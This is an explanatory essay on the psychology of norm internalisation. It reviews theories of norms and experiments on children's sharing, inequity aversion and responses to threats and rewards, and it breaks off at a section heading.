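# How moral norms are internalised, and whether norms that benefit the follower are easier to adopt than norms that demand sacrifice

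## What it means to internalise a norm, and how norms differ in what they cost

Norms are a group's shared rules about what its members must, may or must not do. Some govern killing, promises or the division of food, while others govern clothing or how near to stand to a stranger. Anthropologists find norms in every human society. People follow them for different reasons. A shopkeeper may give correct change because cheating would lose her customers, or because she thinks cheating is wrong. Internalisation is the process by which someone comes to follow a norm for its own sake. Sociologists and anthropologists have long used the term, and psychologists, economists and philosophers have since taken up the idea.

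It is less clear how far self-interest helps people internalise a norm. People keep promises at a loss, and many ignore health rules that would only benefit them, although one might expect a norm that serves its follower to take hold more easily than one that demands sacrifice.

Compliance means doing what a norm requires, for whatever reason. Endorsement means sincerely judging that people ought to follow the norm, even if one doesn't follow it oneself. Someone has internalised a norm when she follows it for its own sake, so she is still motivated to follow it without rewards, punishments or observers. This motive is intrinsic. Her motive is instrumental if she follows the norm as a means to something else, such as money or approval. A sanction is a reward or penalty from other people for following or breaking a norm.

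### The usual test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives the usual test of whether someone has internalised a norm, which is whether they would still comply without an external reward, punishment or social expectation. Someone who complies only for instrumental reasons would stop. In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, the philosopher Daniel Kelly describes a driver who loves speed but stays under 55 miles an hour for fear of a ticket. She accelerates if the limit rises to 80 or if she learns that no police patrol the next stretch. The economist Robert Frank collected cases of people who follow norms with no apparent external incentive, and the philosophers Sripada and Stich (2012) repeat some of them in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*: people tip at highway restaurants they will never revisit, refrain from littering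 on a lonely beach and return lost wallets full of cash.

A sceptic can always invent a selfish motive for such behaviour, such as wanting to impress a passenger who saw the tip, so Sripada and Stich put more weight on laboratory games, in which the experimenter controls who knows what. Players often cooperate in anonymous, one-off games, although each would earn more by defecting whatever the other did. Players also spend money to punish others. In an experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, 240 people played a game in which they contributed to a common pool, and 84.3 per cent of them paid to punish another player at least once, even though the groups changed after every round and no punisher could profit later.

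In these games, however, the experimenter is always watching. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023) reviews more naturalistic studies in which uninvolved bystanders in Western populations seldom accepted a personal loss to punish anyone when nobody was watching. She concludes that the games make people seem more motivated to punish than they are, because players also want to please or impress the people running the study. Her evidence is about punishment, but the same concern plausibly applies to generosity in the laboratory.

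The test can also mislead in the opposite direction, since a person may break a norm she has internalised. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a diner can feel motivated to follow a rule prescribing a 20 per cent tip and still stiff the waiter to save money. Sripada and Stich accordingly claim only that people comply more than they would for instrumental reasons alone, and that those reasons sometimes outweigh the norm. Because a single lapse proves little, researchers need to compare how often people comply when the incentive is present and when it is absent.

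### Two accounts of the motive

Sripada and Stich proposed the model that much later work starts from, in which people have two innate mechanisms for norms. An acquisition mechanism detects cues that a norm holds in the surroundings, infers what the rule is and passes it to an execution mechanism. The execution mechanism stores the rule, recognises the situations where it applies and motivates people to comply and to punish those who do not. Acquisition begins early in childhood and is automatic. Everyone has the same mechanisms but learns the rules from the local culture, which is how the model explains why all societies have norms and why the norms differ so much.

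On this picture, a person has internalised a norm once it is in her database, because the system attaches intrinsic motivation to whatever it stores there. If storage alone supplies the motive, a child should come to care about a rule that demands sacrifice as readily as one that benefits her, provided that the adults around her hold both. Sripada and Stich call the fully unselective version the Pac-Man thesis, after the video-game character that gobbles up everything it gets close to. They use it as a null hypothesis and suspect that it is false. People copy rules imperfectly, and some rules are easier than others to notice, infer or remember, or fit better with the learner's preferences and emotions. When a copying error makes a rule more attractive, the new version is likelier to last. The philosopher Shaun Nichols found such a pattern in sixteenth-century etiquette manuals from northern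 Europe: rules against disgusting acts were more likely than other rules to survive into modern manners. A dislike of sacrifice could gradually weaken rules that demand it in much the same way, though the etiquette manuals provide no evidence of that.

Heyes accepts that people have an intrinsic motive to punish but denies that this reveals an inborn system for norms. A player who pays to punish a stranger may wrongly expect to meet him again, or may be repeating a habit that was rewarded elsewhere. She attributes much of how people acquire norms to general learning processes that humans share with many other species, and argues that children build explicit reasoning about norms on these processes through social interaction. She points to studies in which learning that other people agreed with their judgement activated participants' reward systems, as food or money does. If she is right,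 the rewards of following a rule could matter while a child is still learning it. This need not favour rules that demand little sacrifice, though, because approval is itself a reward, and adults can give a child plenty of it for sharing.

Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, doubt that there is a single mechanism, arguing that the processes behind conformity vary from norm to norm and from person to person. They cite four motives: people copy others who seem to know better, seek praise or avoid blame, feel obliged to meet other people's expectations, or act on their own convictions. Seeking praise is plainly instrumental, unlike acting on conviction. It is harder to tell whether feeling obliged to meet expectations is instrumental, and the main rival to Sripada and Stich's model gives expectations the central role.

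That rival comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*. She counts a rule as a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to conform to it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others conform (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to conform (a normative expectation). Some people must also believe that others may sanction them. A norm can exist where nobody currently acts on it, because a population follows it only if enough of these people think that the conditions hold.

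Bicchieri illustrates a conditional preference for honesty with a man who tells the truth almost without thinking. If asked whether he would still do so in a world where people systematically lied, he may realise that he would not, because it would put him at an obvious disadvantage. She makes the same point with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect; if only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other nothing. A narrowly selfish player most prefers to defect against a cooperator. Bicchieri's norm follower ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, defecting against a cooperator third and cooperating alone last. This player will do whatever she expects the other to do, so the norm turns a conflict of interest into a problem of coordination. In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*,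 Bicchieri and Sontuoso add that theories that merely assume people like equal payoffs cannot capture this dependence on belief.

A rule stored in Sripada and Stich's database should still exert some pull after everyone else has dropped it, whereas on Bicchieri's view the wish to conform would disappear too. Removing the police or onlookers would not show which account is right, because some of Bicchieri's conditional followers don't care about sanctions. They regard other people's expectations as legitimate and feel bound to meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes expectation-based theories as accounts of instrumental motivation, which describes people who need the threat of a sanction well but these followers poorly. A person who complies without being watched or rewarded, so long as she believes that others do their part, has internalised the norm in a conditional form.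 Bicchieri thinks that social norms depend on such beliefs about others but that moral rules can do without them.

### Acceptance, grip and degrees of internalisation

A person's judgement and motives can differ. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), the philosopher Allan Gibbard distinguished accepting a norm from being in its grip. According to Birch's summary in *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), acceptance depends on language and only humans are capable of it, while even a dog can be in the grip of a norm, since that needs no words. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (2009), Gibbard describes accepting a system of norms, as a first approximation, as the state of mind that people express when they make normative assertions. Acceptance in this sense is close to endorsement. Being in the grip of a norm is closer to the automatic motive in Sripada and Stich's model, although Birch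 thinks the phrase covers everything from bare motivational tendencies to quite sophisticated ways of guiding action.

A man whose parents taught him never to leave food on his plate may decide that the rule is silly, tell his own children so, and still feel uneasy whenever he pushes a half-full plate away. He no longer accepts the norm, but it still affects how he feels. Sripada and Stich suggest that the mind may keep "two sets of books", storing explicit moral beliefs separately from the norms that drive quick reactions. They admit that the evidence is thin, but the idea would explain why people who revise their moral opinions so often go on reacting as before. Kelly similarly distinguishes internalised norms from avowed ones, which people adopt deliberately, such as a resolution to stop drinking. An argument can quickly persuade someone to accept a norm, but it may not change what she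 does when she is tired, tempted and alone.

The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci treat internalisation as a matter of degree. Their self-determination theory ranks motives by how far a person has made a rule her own. If a lodger cleans the shared kitchen because the landlord inspects it, her motive is external regulation. If she cleans because she would otherwise feel guilty, it is introjected regulation, since she in effect enforces the rule on herself. If she cleans because she values a kitchen that everyone can use, it is identified regulation, which becomes integrated regulation once that value fits with her other commitments and her sense of who she is. Ryan and Deci count even integrated regulation as extrinsic, because they reserve "intrinsic" for things people do because the activity itself is interesting or enjoyable. Sripada and Stich use "intrinsic" more broadly, for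 following a rule as an end in itself, and that is the sense relevant to norms.

The guilty lodger, who cleans the kitchen even when nobody is home, passes the usual test of internalisation but sits near the bottom of Ryan and Deci's scale. Some definitions deliberately include people like her. The economist Herbert Gintis, whom Kelly quotes, describes internalised norms as enforced partly by shame, guilt and loss of self-esteem. Experiments that find people complying unobserved usually cannot show whether they fear their own conscience or care about what the rule protects.

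### Sorting norms by what they cost

Three quantities are enough to sort norms by what a follower gains or loses: what she loses by complying (c), what she gains by complying (b), and what she gains from other people's compliance (B). A norm is prudential if b exceeds c, so she is better off following it whatever others do. It is a norm of mutual advantage if b is smaller than c but b + B is larger. Each person would then do better by not complying, but all do better if everyone complies than if nobody does. If even b + B is smaller than c, the norm is self-sacrificial, and the follower ends up worse off even if everyone else complies.

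In Fehr and Gächter's game, four players start with 20 tokens each. Tokens contributed to a common pool are multiplied by 1.6, and the pool is then split equally among all four, regardless of who contributed. If only one player contributes, and she puts in all 20, her tokens become 32 and she gets back 8, a loss of 12. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. A player who keeps his tokens while the other three contribute all of theirs ends with 44. Here c is 20, b is 8 and B is 24 (8 tokens from each of the other three players), so a norm of contributing is a norm of mutual advantage.

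Only the multiplier has to change to move the norm into another class. Suppose that n players each contribute c tokens and that the pool grows by a factor m. Then b = mc/n, B = (n − 1)mc/n, and the two add up to mc. Contributing is prudential when m is greater than n, mutually advantageous when m lies between 1 and n, and self-sacrificial when m is below 1. With four players and 20 tokens each:

| Multiplier | b | B | Lone contributor ends with | Each ends with if all contribute | Kind of norm |
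|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 120 | prudential |
| 1.6 | 8 | 24 | 8 | 32 | mutual advantage |
| 0.8 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 16 | self-sacrificial |

A shrinking pool represents most real sacrifice poorly, because the missing tokens usually go to somebody: strangers, animals, a later generation, or some members of the group at the expense of others. The classification counts only the follower's own gains and losses, so a self-sacrificial norm can still do a great deal of good. The same norm can also fall into different classes for different people. A rule that everyone should help repair the sea wall may be mutually advantageous for families on the shore but a loss for the family on the hill.

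Conventions fit the scheme less neatly. Driving on the right benefits a driver greatly when others do it and is dangerous when they drive on the left, so b depends on what other people do. Bicchieri distinguishes conventions from social norms for a related reason. Following a convention does not conflict with self-interest, whereas social norms, as she defines them, apply in situations that combine a conflict of interest with a chance of joint gain. These are roughly the cases of mutual advantage.

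b and c exclude sanctions. In Fehr and Gächter's game, a player could spend 1 token to remove 3 from someone else. When the other three players contribute everything, a player who keeps their tokens ends up with 44, and one who contributes ends up with 32. Four tokens' worth of punishment cancels that difference, and a fifth leaves the player who kept their tokens with 29. Contributing is then the prudent choice, although the pool's payouts have not changed. Punishment can also make it prudent to follow a rule with no merit. With a multiplier of 0.8, contributing to the pool leaves everyone poorer, but six tokens' worth of punishment for not contributing would make it prudent. If penalties counted towards b, every well-enforced norm would be prudential, and comparing prudential norms with costly ones would only compare strong enforcement with weak. Whether rewards and fines help a norm persist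 after they are removed is a question for experiments.

A person who has internalised a norm may feel proud when she keeps it and miserable when she does not. If b and c included those feelings, any norm, even a self-sacrificial one, would become prudential for the people who have internalised it most deeply. Bicchieri notes that a self-interested person may cooperate simply to "feel good". For sorting norms, b and c therefore also exclude these feelings and cover only what a follower would gain or lose if she did not yet care about the norm.

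The usual test of internalisation, whether people still comply without observers or fines, is weaker for prudential norms because the private benefit, b, remains. Someone who wears a seat belt on an empty road may have internalised the rule, or she may simply want to avoid injury. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to remove the private benefit as well, or convince people that it had gone, and see who still complied. A norm that demands sacrifice offers no such benefit, so complying with it in private is much better evidence of internalisation.

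### Five measures of ease

"Easier to adopt" can mean that people learn a norm more readily, that more of them endorse it, that more comply with it, that they keep to it over time and when unobserved, or that it spreads further through a population. A norm that is easier to adopt in one of these senses is often not easier in another.

People can learn a norm without changing their behaviour. Kelly mentions a scholar of ancient Greece who knows the norms of Sparta in great detail but feels no urge to live by them. Endorsing a norm does not guarantee compliance either. Bicchieri observes that people in some countries sincerely condemn bribery but still pay bribes. Compliance figures can also miss evasion, because people who avoid the situations where a norm applies never break it. Bicchieri retells the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who had norms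 of sharing and of repaying help. They hunted alone and in secret to avoid meeting anyone with a claim on the catch, and mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could help and put them in his debt.

Kelly's driver complies only until the police are gone, and so ranks high on compliance but very low on keeping the norm. Norms about private conduct can produce the same split on a larger scale. Bicchieri's example is a norm against premarital sex, which people may support in public but ignore in private. She conjectures that such norms may last longer than others because nobody directly sees how many people break them, and that they may break down very quickly once that number becomes public knowledge.

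A norm can even hold throughout a population that barely endorses it. Bicchieri suggests that many Muslim women may dislike having to wear the veil and may not believe that anyone ought to wear it, except for prudential reasons. But each sees the others veiled, may take this as a sign of deep religious conviction, and infers that they expect the same of her. She complies, and her compliance becomes part of the evidence her neighbours rely on. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A count of veils in the street would show very high compliance and spread, even though a confidential survey might find very little endorsement.

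## Children who know the sharing rule before they follow it

Young children can state a rule of fair sharing years before they will give up something of their own to follow it. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, gave four scratch-and-sniff stickers to each of 102 children at the Boston Museum of Science. Some of the children could put any number of their stickers in an envelope for another child who would visit later. They then said how many stickers a different child in the same position should give. The rest said how many they should share themselves, and guessed how many an earlier visitor had shared with them. In a second study, 59 more children predicted how many they would give if they had the chance. As far as the children knew, anyone who gave stickers away would get nothing back, so the norm of equal sharing demanded a sacrifice.

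| Average number of stickers, out of 4 | Ages 3–4 | Ages 5–6 | Ages 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I should share | 1.76 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Another child should share | 2.40 | 2.35 | 1.90 |
| Another child did share (guess) | 2.82 | 2.20 | 2.25 |
| I would share (prediction) | 0.94 | 1.37 | 2.09 |
| Actually shared | 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.71 |

Children of every age endorsed a nearly equal split, but the youngest gave away half a sticker on average, and only the 7- and 8-year-olds came near to giving two. The samples were small (eleven 3- and 4-year-olds made a real choice), and the children who said what they themselves should share were a different group from those who shared. A better comparison uses the children who both shared and said what another child should share. Of these, 70 per cent of the youngest group gave less than they said the other child should, against 58 per cent of the middle group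 and 24 per cent of the oldest. The children had evidently learned and endorsed the norm by the age of 3 or 4, but began to comply with it only several years later.

### Why the gap closes

The younger children said that they too should share equally. The 3- and 4-year-olds also guessed that the earlier visitor had left them almost three stickers out of four, though this may have been wishful thinking. These children met the first of Bicchieri's two conditions, the belief that enough others conform, but kept their stickers anyway. Nobody asked them about the second, whether they thought others expected them to share.

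Weak self-control probably does not explain why young children fail to share. Smith and colleagues tested self-control with a game in which children had to say "night" when they saw a picture of the sun and "day" when they saw the moon. Older children did better at it, but their scores did not explain why they also shared more. The children's predictions are stronger evidence, because younger children who meant to share and then gave in to temptation should have predicted that they would share, and instead they correctly predicted that they would keep most of the stickers. Self-control might matter more where fairness means not grabbing from a pile, since in this study the stickers were already in front of the child and keeping them took no effort.

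Smith and colleagues conclude that as children get older, they give the norm more weight against their own desires. When the researchers asked children why they had divided the stickers as they did, 20 per cent of the classifiable answers from the youngest group mentioned fairness or kindness, and 81 per cent from the oldest. The kind of reason a child gave also accounted statistically for the link between age and sharing. But the children gave their reasons after they had chosen, so the sharing may have produced the reasons, since a girl who has just handed over half her stickers is unlikely to explain that she wanted to keep them all.

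The gap between knowing the rule and following it is a problem for Sripada and Stich's model, in which storing a norm is enough to motivate a person to follow it. They could reply that a 3-year-old who recites the rule holds it only as an explicit belief, which their "two sets of books" account keeps separate from stored norms. Or they could say that the motive is present but weaker than the desire for stickers. The second reply fits the idea that the norm gains weight with age, but it also means that a child can store a norm for years without following it when that requires giving something up.

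Older children seem to follow the sharing norm partly for its own sake, at least over the few minutes an experiment lasts. The experimenter could see what they did, so they may have shared only to look good. But Smith and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which sharing still increased with age, one where children chose in private and one where the experimenter covered her eyes.

Children's expectations of how a wrongdoer feels also change with age. When researchers tell them a story in which a boy harms someone to get a toy, four-year-olds often say that he feels good because he got the toy. By about age 8, children are much more likely to say that he feels bad, and they mention the wrong he did. Psychologists call the younger children's pattern the "happy victimizer", and it appears even in children who know that hurting and stealing are wrong.

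If guilt helps enforce an internalised norm, as in Gintis's definition, then a child who expects a thief to feel only pleasure seems to lack that enforcement. But a 4-year-old who says the thief is happy may mean, correctly, that he got what he wanted, and she might still feel terrible if she took the toy herself. Still, children stop expecting the thief to feel only pleasure at about the age when they start to share equally, and Smith and colleagues point to evidence that the two changes are connected.

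### Refusing less and refusing more

In the sticker task, fairness always favoured the other child, but it can also favour the child who is choosing. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) compared the two cases in a larger experiment, *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, with 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. Each pair sat face to face across a device with two trays, on which an experimenter placed food treats. One child, the actor, decided for both. If the actor pulled a green handle, the trays tipped outwards and each child received the treats on their side. If the actor pulled a red handle, all the treats fell into a bowl in the middle and neither child got any.

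Each actor accepted or refused sixteen offers. Eight offers gave both children one treat. The other eight were unequal, and always gave some actors one treat and their partner four, and other actors four treats and their partner one. A child who refused unequal offers more often than equal ones showed inequity aversion, a willingness to give something up to avoid inequality. Refusing to get less than the partner is called disadvantageous inequity aversion, and refusing to get more is called advantageous inequity aversion.

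Children in all seven countries came to refuse the smaller share. They did so by the age of 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada, and latest in Mexico, by 10. Only children in the United States, Canada and Uganda came to refuse the larger share, and they did so several years after they began refusing the smaller one. Earlier studies had found the same order. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues, 2013) reported that children began refusing the smaller share at around 4 and the larger share at around 8. *I had so much it didn't seem fair* (Blake and McAuliffe, 2011) reported that eight-year-olds refused both kinds of unequal offer.

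It is tempting to read this as a self-serving norm ("I must not get less than you") taking hold before a costly one ("I must not get more than you"). But the red handle always costs the actor something:

| Offer (actor–partner) | Actor loses by refusing | Partner loses | Actor's lead if accepted | Actor's lead if refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1–4 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 4 | 1 | +3 | 0 |

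A child who cared only about treats would never refuse any. Narrow self-interest can at most partly explain why children refused the smaller share at a younger age than the larger one, since refusing the smaller share meant giving up one treat and refusing the larger meant giving up four. The game can't show how much of the delay comes from that difference. A competitive child, who wants above all not to fall behind, would behave much as the younger children did, giving up one treat to avoid being three behind but happily keeping a lead of three.

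An experiment with 4- to 9-year-olds and adults partly supports rivalry as an explanation. In *Children reject inequity out of spite*, McAuliffe, Blake and Warneken (2014) tested whether people refuse a smaller share to deprive the other person or out of frustration. As the Yale Daily News described the set-up, an actor who refused one Skittle sometimes also destroyed the partner's four, while at other times the partner had already received four and kept them whatever the actor did. A frustrated child should refuse in both cases. Children refused more often when refusing took the partner's sweets away, which the researchers attributed to spite, but adults showed no such difference.

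This does not quite separate spite from fairness. When the partner keeps four Skittles either way, refusing turns one against four into none against four, which is less equal, so a child who wanted equality would accept too. But the younger children in the inequity game readily refused to get less and did not mind getting more, which is evidence against fairness. Blake and colleagues leave open whether children apply a fairness norm first to wrongs against themselves or are guarding their status against a competitor. Concern for status would also help explain the late refusals in Mexico, where the researchers tested children from a small Maya village and most pairs already knew each other. The researchers suggest, only as a possibility, that children there compete less or envy each other less.

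Frustration probably still plays some part when children refuse a smaller share. *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* (2022) notes that people also turn down disappointing shares when no one else stands to gain or lose. In the 2013 experiments, McAuliffe and colleagues found that children refused larger shares almost only when there was a peer to share with, so these refusals look much more like obedience to a social norm. Children can refuse a smaller share without following any norm, so such refusals are weak evidence that self-serving norms come first.

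The later age at which children refuse an advantage also depends on the task. Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, repeated an earlier experiment with 120 Finnish children aged 4 to 8. As in the original study, the 6- to 8-year-olds preferred to throw a resource away rather than keep it and have more than someone else. The 5-year-olds did too. Throwing away one spare item is a smaller sacrifice than giving up four treats, which may partly explain why these children did it so young.

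### When local norms begin to count

Children in four of Blake's seven countries did not refuse larger shares at any age tested. They may have failed to internalise a norm of equality, or the adults around them may have held no such norm. The researchers suspected that local culture explained the difference between countries, because Western parents and schools stress equality and the Ugandan schools in the study often hosted Western teachers. But they had not measured what the adults in each place thought was right.

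*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 255 adults and 833 children aged 4 to 17, in eight populations from foragers to city dwellers. Participants chose between keeping two rewards and keeping one while an absent, anonymous peer got the other. Just over half of the American adults chose to share, compared with about a fifth of the Shuar in Ecuador and of the Hadza, who are foragers in Tanzania. Adults shared more if they thought sharing was the correct choice, and also if other people in their society thought so.

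Children's choices began to resemble those of local adults after about age 8, and the resemblance became statistically reliable after about 10. Children therefore did not become more generous with age in every society. A Shuar child who becomes more like the adults, for example, will usually keep both rewards.

The researchers also tested how children respond to a norm they have just heard. Before choosing, each child watched a short video in which a local adult talked about the two options. In one version the adult said that sharing was right and keeping both rewards was wrong, in another the adult said the opposite, and in a third the adult said both were fine. This comes close to directly comparing a norm that demands sacrifice with one that benefits the follower, because a child who obeys the selfish message gains a reward whatever anyone else does. In the six societies that saw all three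 versions, both the generous and the selfish message influenced children's choices, but the generous one raised sharing by more than the selfish one lowered it (regression coefficients of 1.47 and −1.03). Children responded reliably to the generous message from the age of 6 or 7, with some sign that older children responded more strongly. The effect of the selfish message was less consistent and changed little with age.

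The selfish norm was not necessarily harder to follow. When most children already keep both rewards, telling them to do so can change few choices, even if nearly all of them then keep both.

McAuliffe, Raihani and Dunham found a different age pattern in *Children are sensitive to norms of giving* (2017). They gave 4- to 9-year-olds resources to divide and presented either a selfish norm of giving away 20 per cent or a generous norm of giving away 80 per cent. Children generally gave more after hearing the generous norm. But the younger ones complied more readily with the selfish norm, while the older ones responded more to the generous norm and even then stopped at half. The younger children's response is the best evidence here that a self-serving norm is easier to comply with. However, the selfish norm may only have given them permission to do what they already wanted, in which case they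 had not internalised anything. The older children's limit of half suggests that the norm of equal sharing, which they already held, restricted how much a new norm could increase their giving.

In *Modeling social norms increasingly influences costly sharing in middle childhood* (2018), House and Tomasello found that a message influenced German children aged 6 to 11 most when it said which choice was "right". By ages 9 to 11, children may not need to be told the rule. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (2025), researchers used a slideshow to introduce children of that age to an imaginary neighbourhood whose residents treated one another either well or badly. The children inferred how people there were supposed to act and changed how much they gave to match.

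According to Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development*, a 2026 study in *Science Advances* by the psychologist Dorsa Amir and colleagues used four games to test more than 400 children aged 5 to 13 in the United States, Canada, Peru, Uganda and Shuar communities in Ecuador. The researchers also asked children and adults what the right choice was. Younger children everywhere mostly looked after themselves. From about age 8, children's behaviour moved towards what their own community valued. In some societies that meant refusing unfair advantages. Shuar children instead concentrated on making the most of the resources and avoiding waste, which their community approved of.

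Pulling the red handle to refuse an offer of four treats against one destroys all five treats. Where people think it wrong to waste food, a child who accepts the offer may be following the local norm and benefiting from it, so her acceptance doesn't show that she found a norm of equality too demanding to adopt. Amir's team also found that children often knew the right answer about honesty before they consistently acted on it, but that children and adults in all five societies largely agreed on forgiving accidental mistakes.

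### Requests, prohibitions and personal cost

A norm can be hard for a child to follow for reasons other than the sacrifice it demands. In *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life* (2001), the psychologist Grazyna Kochanska and her colleagues Coy and Murray observed children at four ages between 14 and 45 months. Mothers asked them to keep at a dull job, such as tidying up toys, and forbade them to touch certain attractive toys. At every age the children found the request harder than the prohibition. Both rules demanded some sacrifice and neither benefited the child, so self-interest does not explain the difference. Tidying up may just take more sustained effort than leaving toys alone, or parents may enforce prohibitions more firmly.

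Older children and adults show a similar asymmetry in what they endorse. Zhou (2026) questioned 32 children aged 11 to 14 and 79 adults for a Berkeley dissertation, *Is It Good to be Good?* When asked in general terms, 86 per cent said that acting morally is good for the person who does it, mostly because it feels good or improves relations with other people. But 87 per cent agreed that it is sometimes not good for that person. Children were slightly less likely than adults to admit such exceptions, and more likely to believe that good things happen to people who do good.

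Zhou then described specific situations, varying what the helper would give up and how much the other person needed help. In one, a boy has dropped his stationery and a passer-by could help him pick it up. If helping meant missing a bus and waiting another 15 minutes, 73 per cent of participants said that the passer-by should help. If it meant missing the tryouts for a football team, only 20 per cent did. Among the children, support fell from 100 to 31 per cent. The sacrifice mattered less when the passer-by could stop a boy from being bullied. In that case, 98 per cent favoured stepping in if it meant missing a bus, and 60 per cent still did if the passer-by risked being bullied or hurt himself.

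The other two situations involved prohibitions. In one, a girl finds ten dollars that another girl has dropped. In the other, someone offers a headteacher a bribe. Nearly everyone said that the girl should return the money and the headteacher should refuse the bribe, whether the gain was small or large. Many of them also thought that keeping the money or taking the bribe would be good for the person who did it. But when they judged that helping would be bad for the helper, they usually also said that he didn't have to help and shouldn't.

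People can therefore support a norm even when they believe that breaking it would be beneficial, but this held much more for the prohibitions than for the calls to help. The stakes were not matched, since ten dollars is a smaller temptation than a place on the team. However, people also rejected the larger bribe, which was a considerable sum. Zhou's participants were also judging imaginary people and had nothing to lose themselves. Smith's 3-year-olds were just as ready to say what someone else should do, yet they kept nearly all their own stickers.

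## Threats, rewards and fines: when incentives help a norm take hold

Adults can threaten a child or promise her a reward, and she will often comply at once with a rule she knows but isn't yet ready to follow on her own. Psychologists and economists have measured how well people comply with a norm while an incentive lasts and how well they keep to it afterwards. Their experiments provide much less evidence about whether people endorse the norm.

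### The forbidden toy

Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, tested 22 children aged about 4 at the Harvard Preschool. Each child ranked five toys by choosing between them in pairs. The experimenter then put the child's second favourite on a table, told the child not to play with it, and left the room for ten minutes. In the mild version, he said he would be annoyed if the child played with it. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was just a baby. Every child went through both versions, about 45 days apart, and half had the mild one first.

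No child played with the toy under either threat, although one or two touched it. The threats made a difference when the children ranked the toys again:

| Liking for the toy afterwards | Rose | Stayed the same | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat (22 children) | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat (the same 22) | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| No threat, toy taken away (11 of them) | 7 | 4 | 0 |

In the last version, which half the children did some weeks later, the experimenter carried the toy out of the room. The children's liking for it rose about as often as after a severe threat, so the severe threat had probably not made the toy more attractive, but the mild threat had made it less attractive. The difference between the two threats may have lasted. Forty-five days after their first session, 5 of the 11 children who had heard the mild threat ranked the toy lower than before, compared with 2 of the 11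 who had heard the severe one. With so few children, this could be chance.

Freedman tested behaviour as well as liking in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965). He told children not to play with a very desirable toy, under a severe or mild threat, and left them alone with it. Several weeks later, when the threat no longer applied, those who had resisted got a second chance to play with it. The textbook chapter *Changing attitudes by changing behavior* reports that the effect of the mild threat persisted.

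Aronson and Carlsmith explained their result with cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people find it unpleasant to have two beliefs that clash and tend to change one of them. A child who leaves the toy alone knows that she wants it and that she isn't playing with it. A severe threat gives her plenty of reason not to play, but the experimenter's annoyance is hardly reason enough, so she gives herself another reason by deciding that the toy isn't much good. Psychologists call this insufficient justification.

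Festinger and Carlsmith, who tested the idea on adults in 1959, made the strength of dissonance depend on D/(D + C), where D is the total weight of the beliefs that clash with what the person did and C is the total weight of those that support it. If wanting the toy has a weight of 4, a mild threat with a weight of 1 gives 4/5, while a severe threat with a weight of 12 gives 1/4. Dissonance is therefore greatest when the threat is only just strong enough to make the child obey. With a weaker threat, she plays with the toy and has no restraint to explain.

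Another explanation doesn't depend on discomfort. People may work out what they like partly from their own behaviour, so a child who has ignored a toy for ten minutes without much reason may conclude that she doesn't care for it.

On both accounts the child has changed her mind about the toy, but she may not have come to care about the rule. The rule kept her from playing with something she wanted. Once she wants it less, the rule is easier to obey, so she could pass Freedman's test without having internalised it. Aronson and Carlsmith hoped that mild threats could also instil values, so that a child mildly threatened for hitting would come to think badly of aggression. They cited studies in which children whose parents punished aggression severely were more aggressive, but aggressive children may provoke harsher punishment.

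### Doubts about the theory

The effect of a small incentive may also depend on whether people feel free to refuse. *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude* (1967) reports two experiments in which a small payment changed people's attitudes more than a large one only if they learned the amount while they could still decline. If they had already committed themselves, the larger payment had more effect. This would make a mild threat less effective for a child who thinks she has no choice.

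A much larger study found that feeling free to refuse had no detectable effect on how much people's opinions changed. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 people through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Students wrote arguments for a policy they opposed, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminded some of them that they were free to refuse and simply told others to begin. According to the theory, students who felt free had less outside reason for what they wrote, so their opinions should have shifted more. Support for the policy rose by 1.00 point among the students reminded of their freedom and by 0.97 among the others. It rose by 0.47 among students who wrote about something neutral, so arguing for the policy did seem to change opinions. The 1983 experiment on which the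 researchers modelled theirs had found a very large difference between the free and instructed groups, with ten people in each.

Critics objected that students in the low-choice group still felt moderately free, which could have produced dissonance in both groups. In their reply, *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) point to earlier studies that reported the effect even though low-choice participants in those studies felt even freer. They also stress that they tested one procedure and did not disprove the theory.

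The forbidden-toy experiments used children and varied the size of a threat, so this failure doesn't directly refute them. But it weakens the case for the mechanism proposed to explain them, and Aronson and Carlsmith's result rests on 22 children. It would be unwise to base advice to parents on that result.

### Rewards for something people already like

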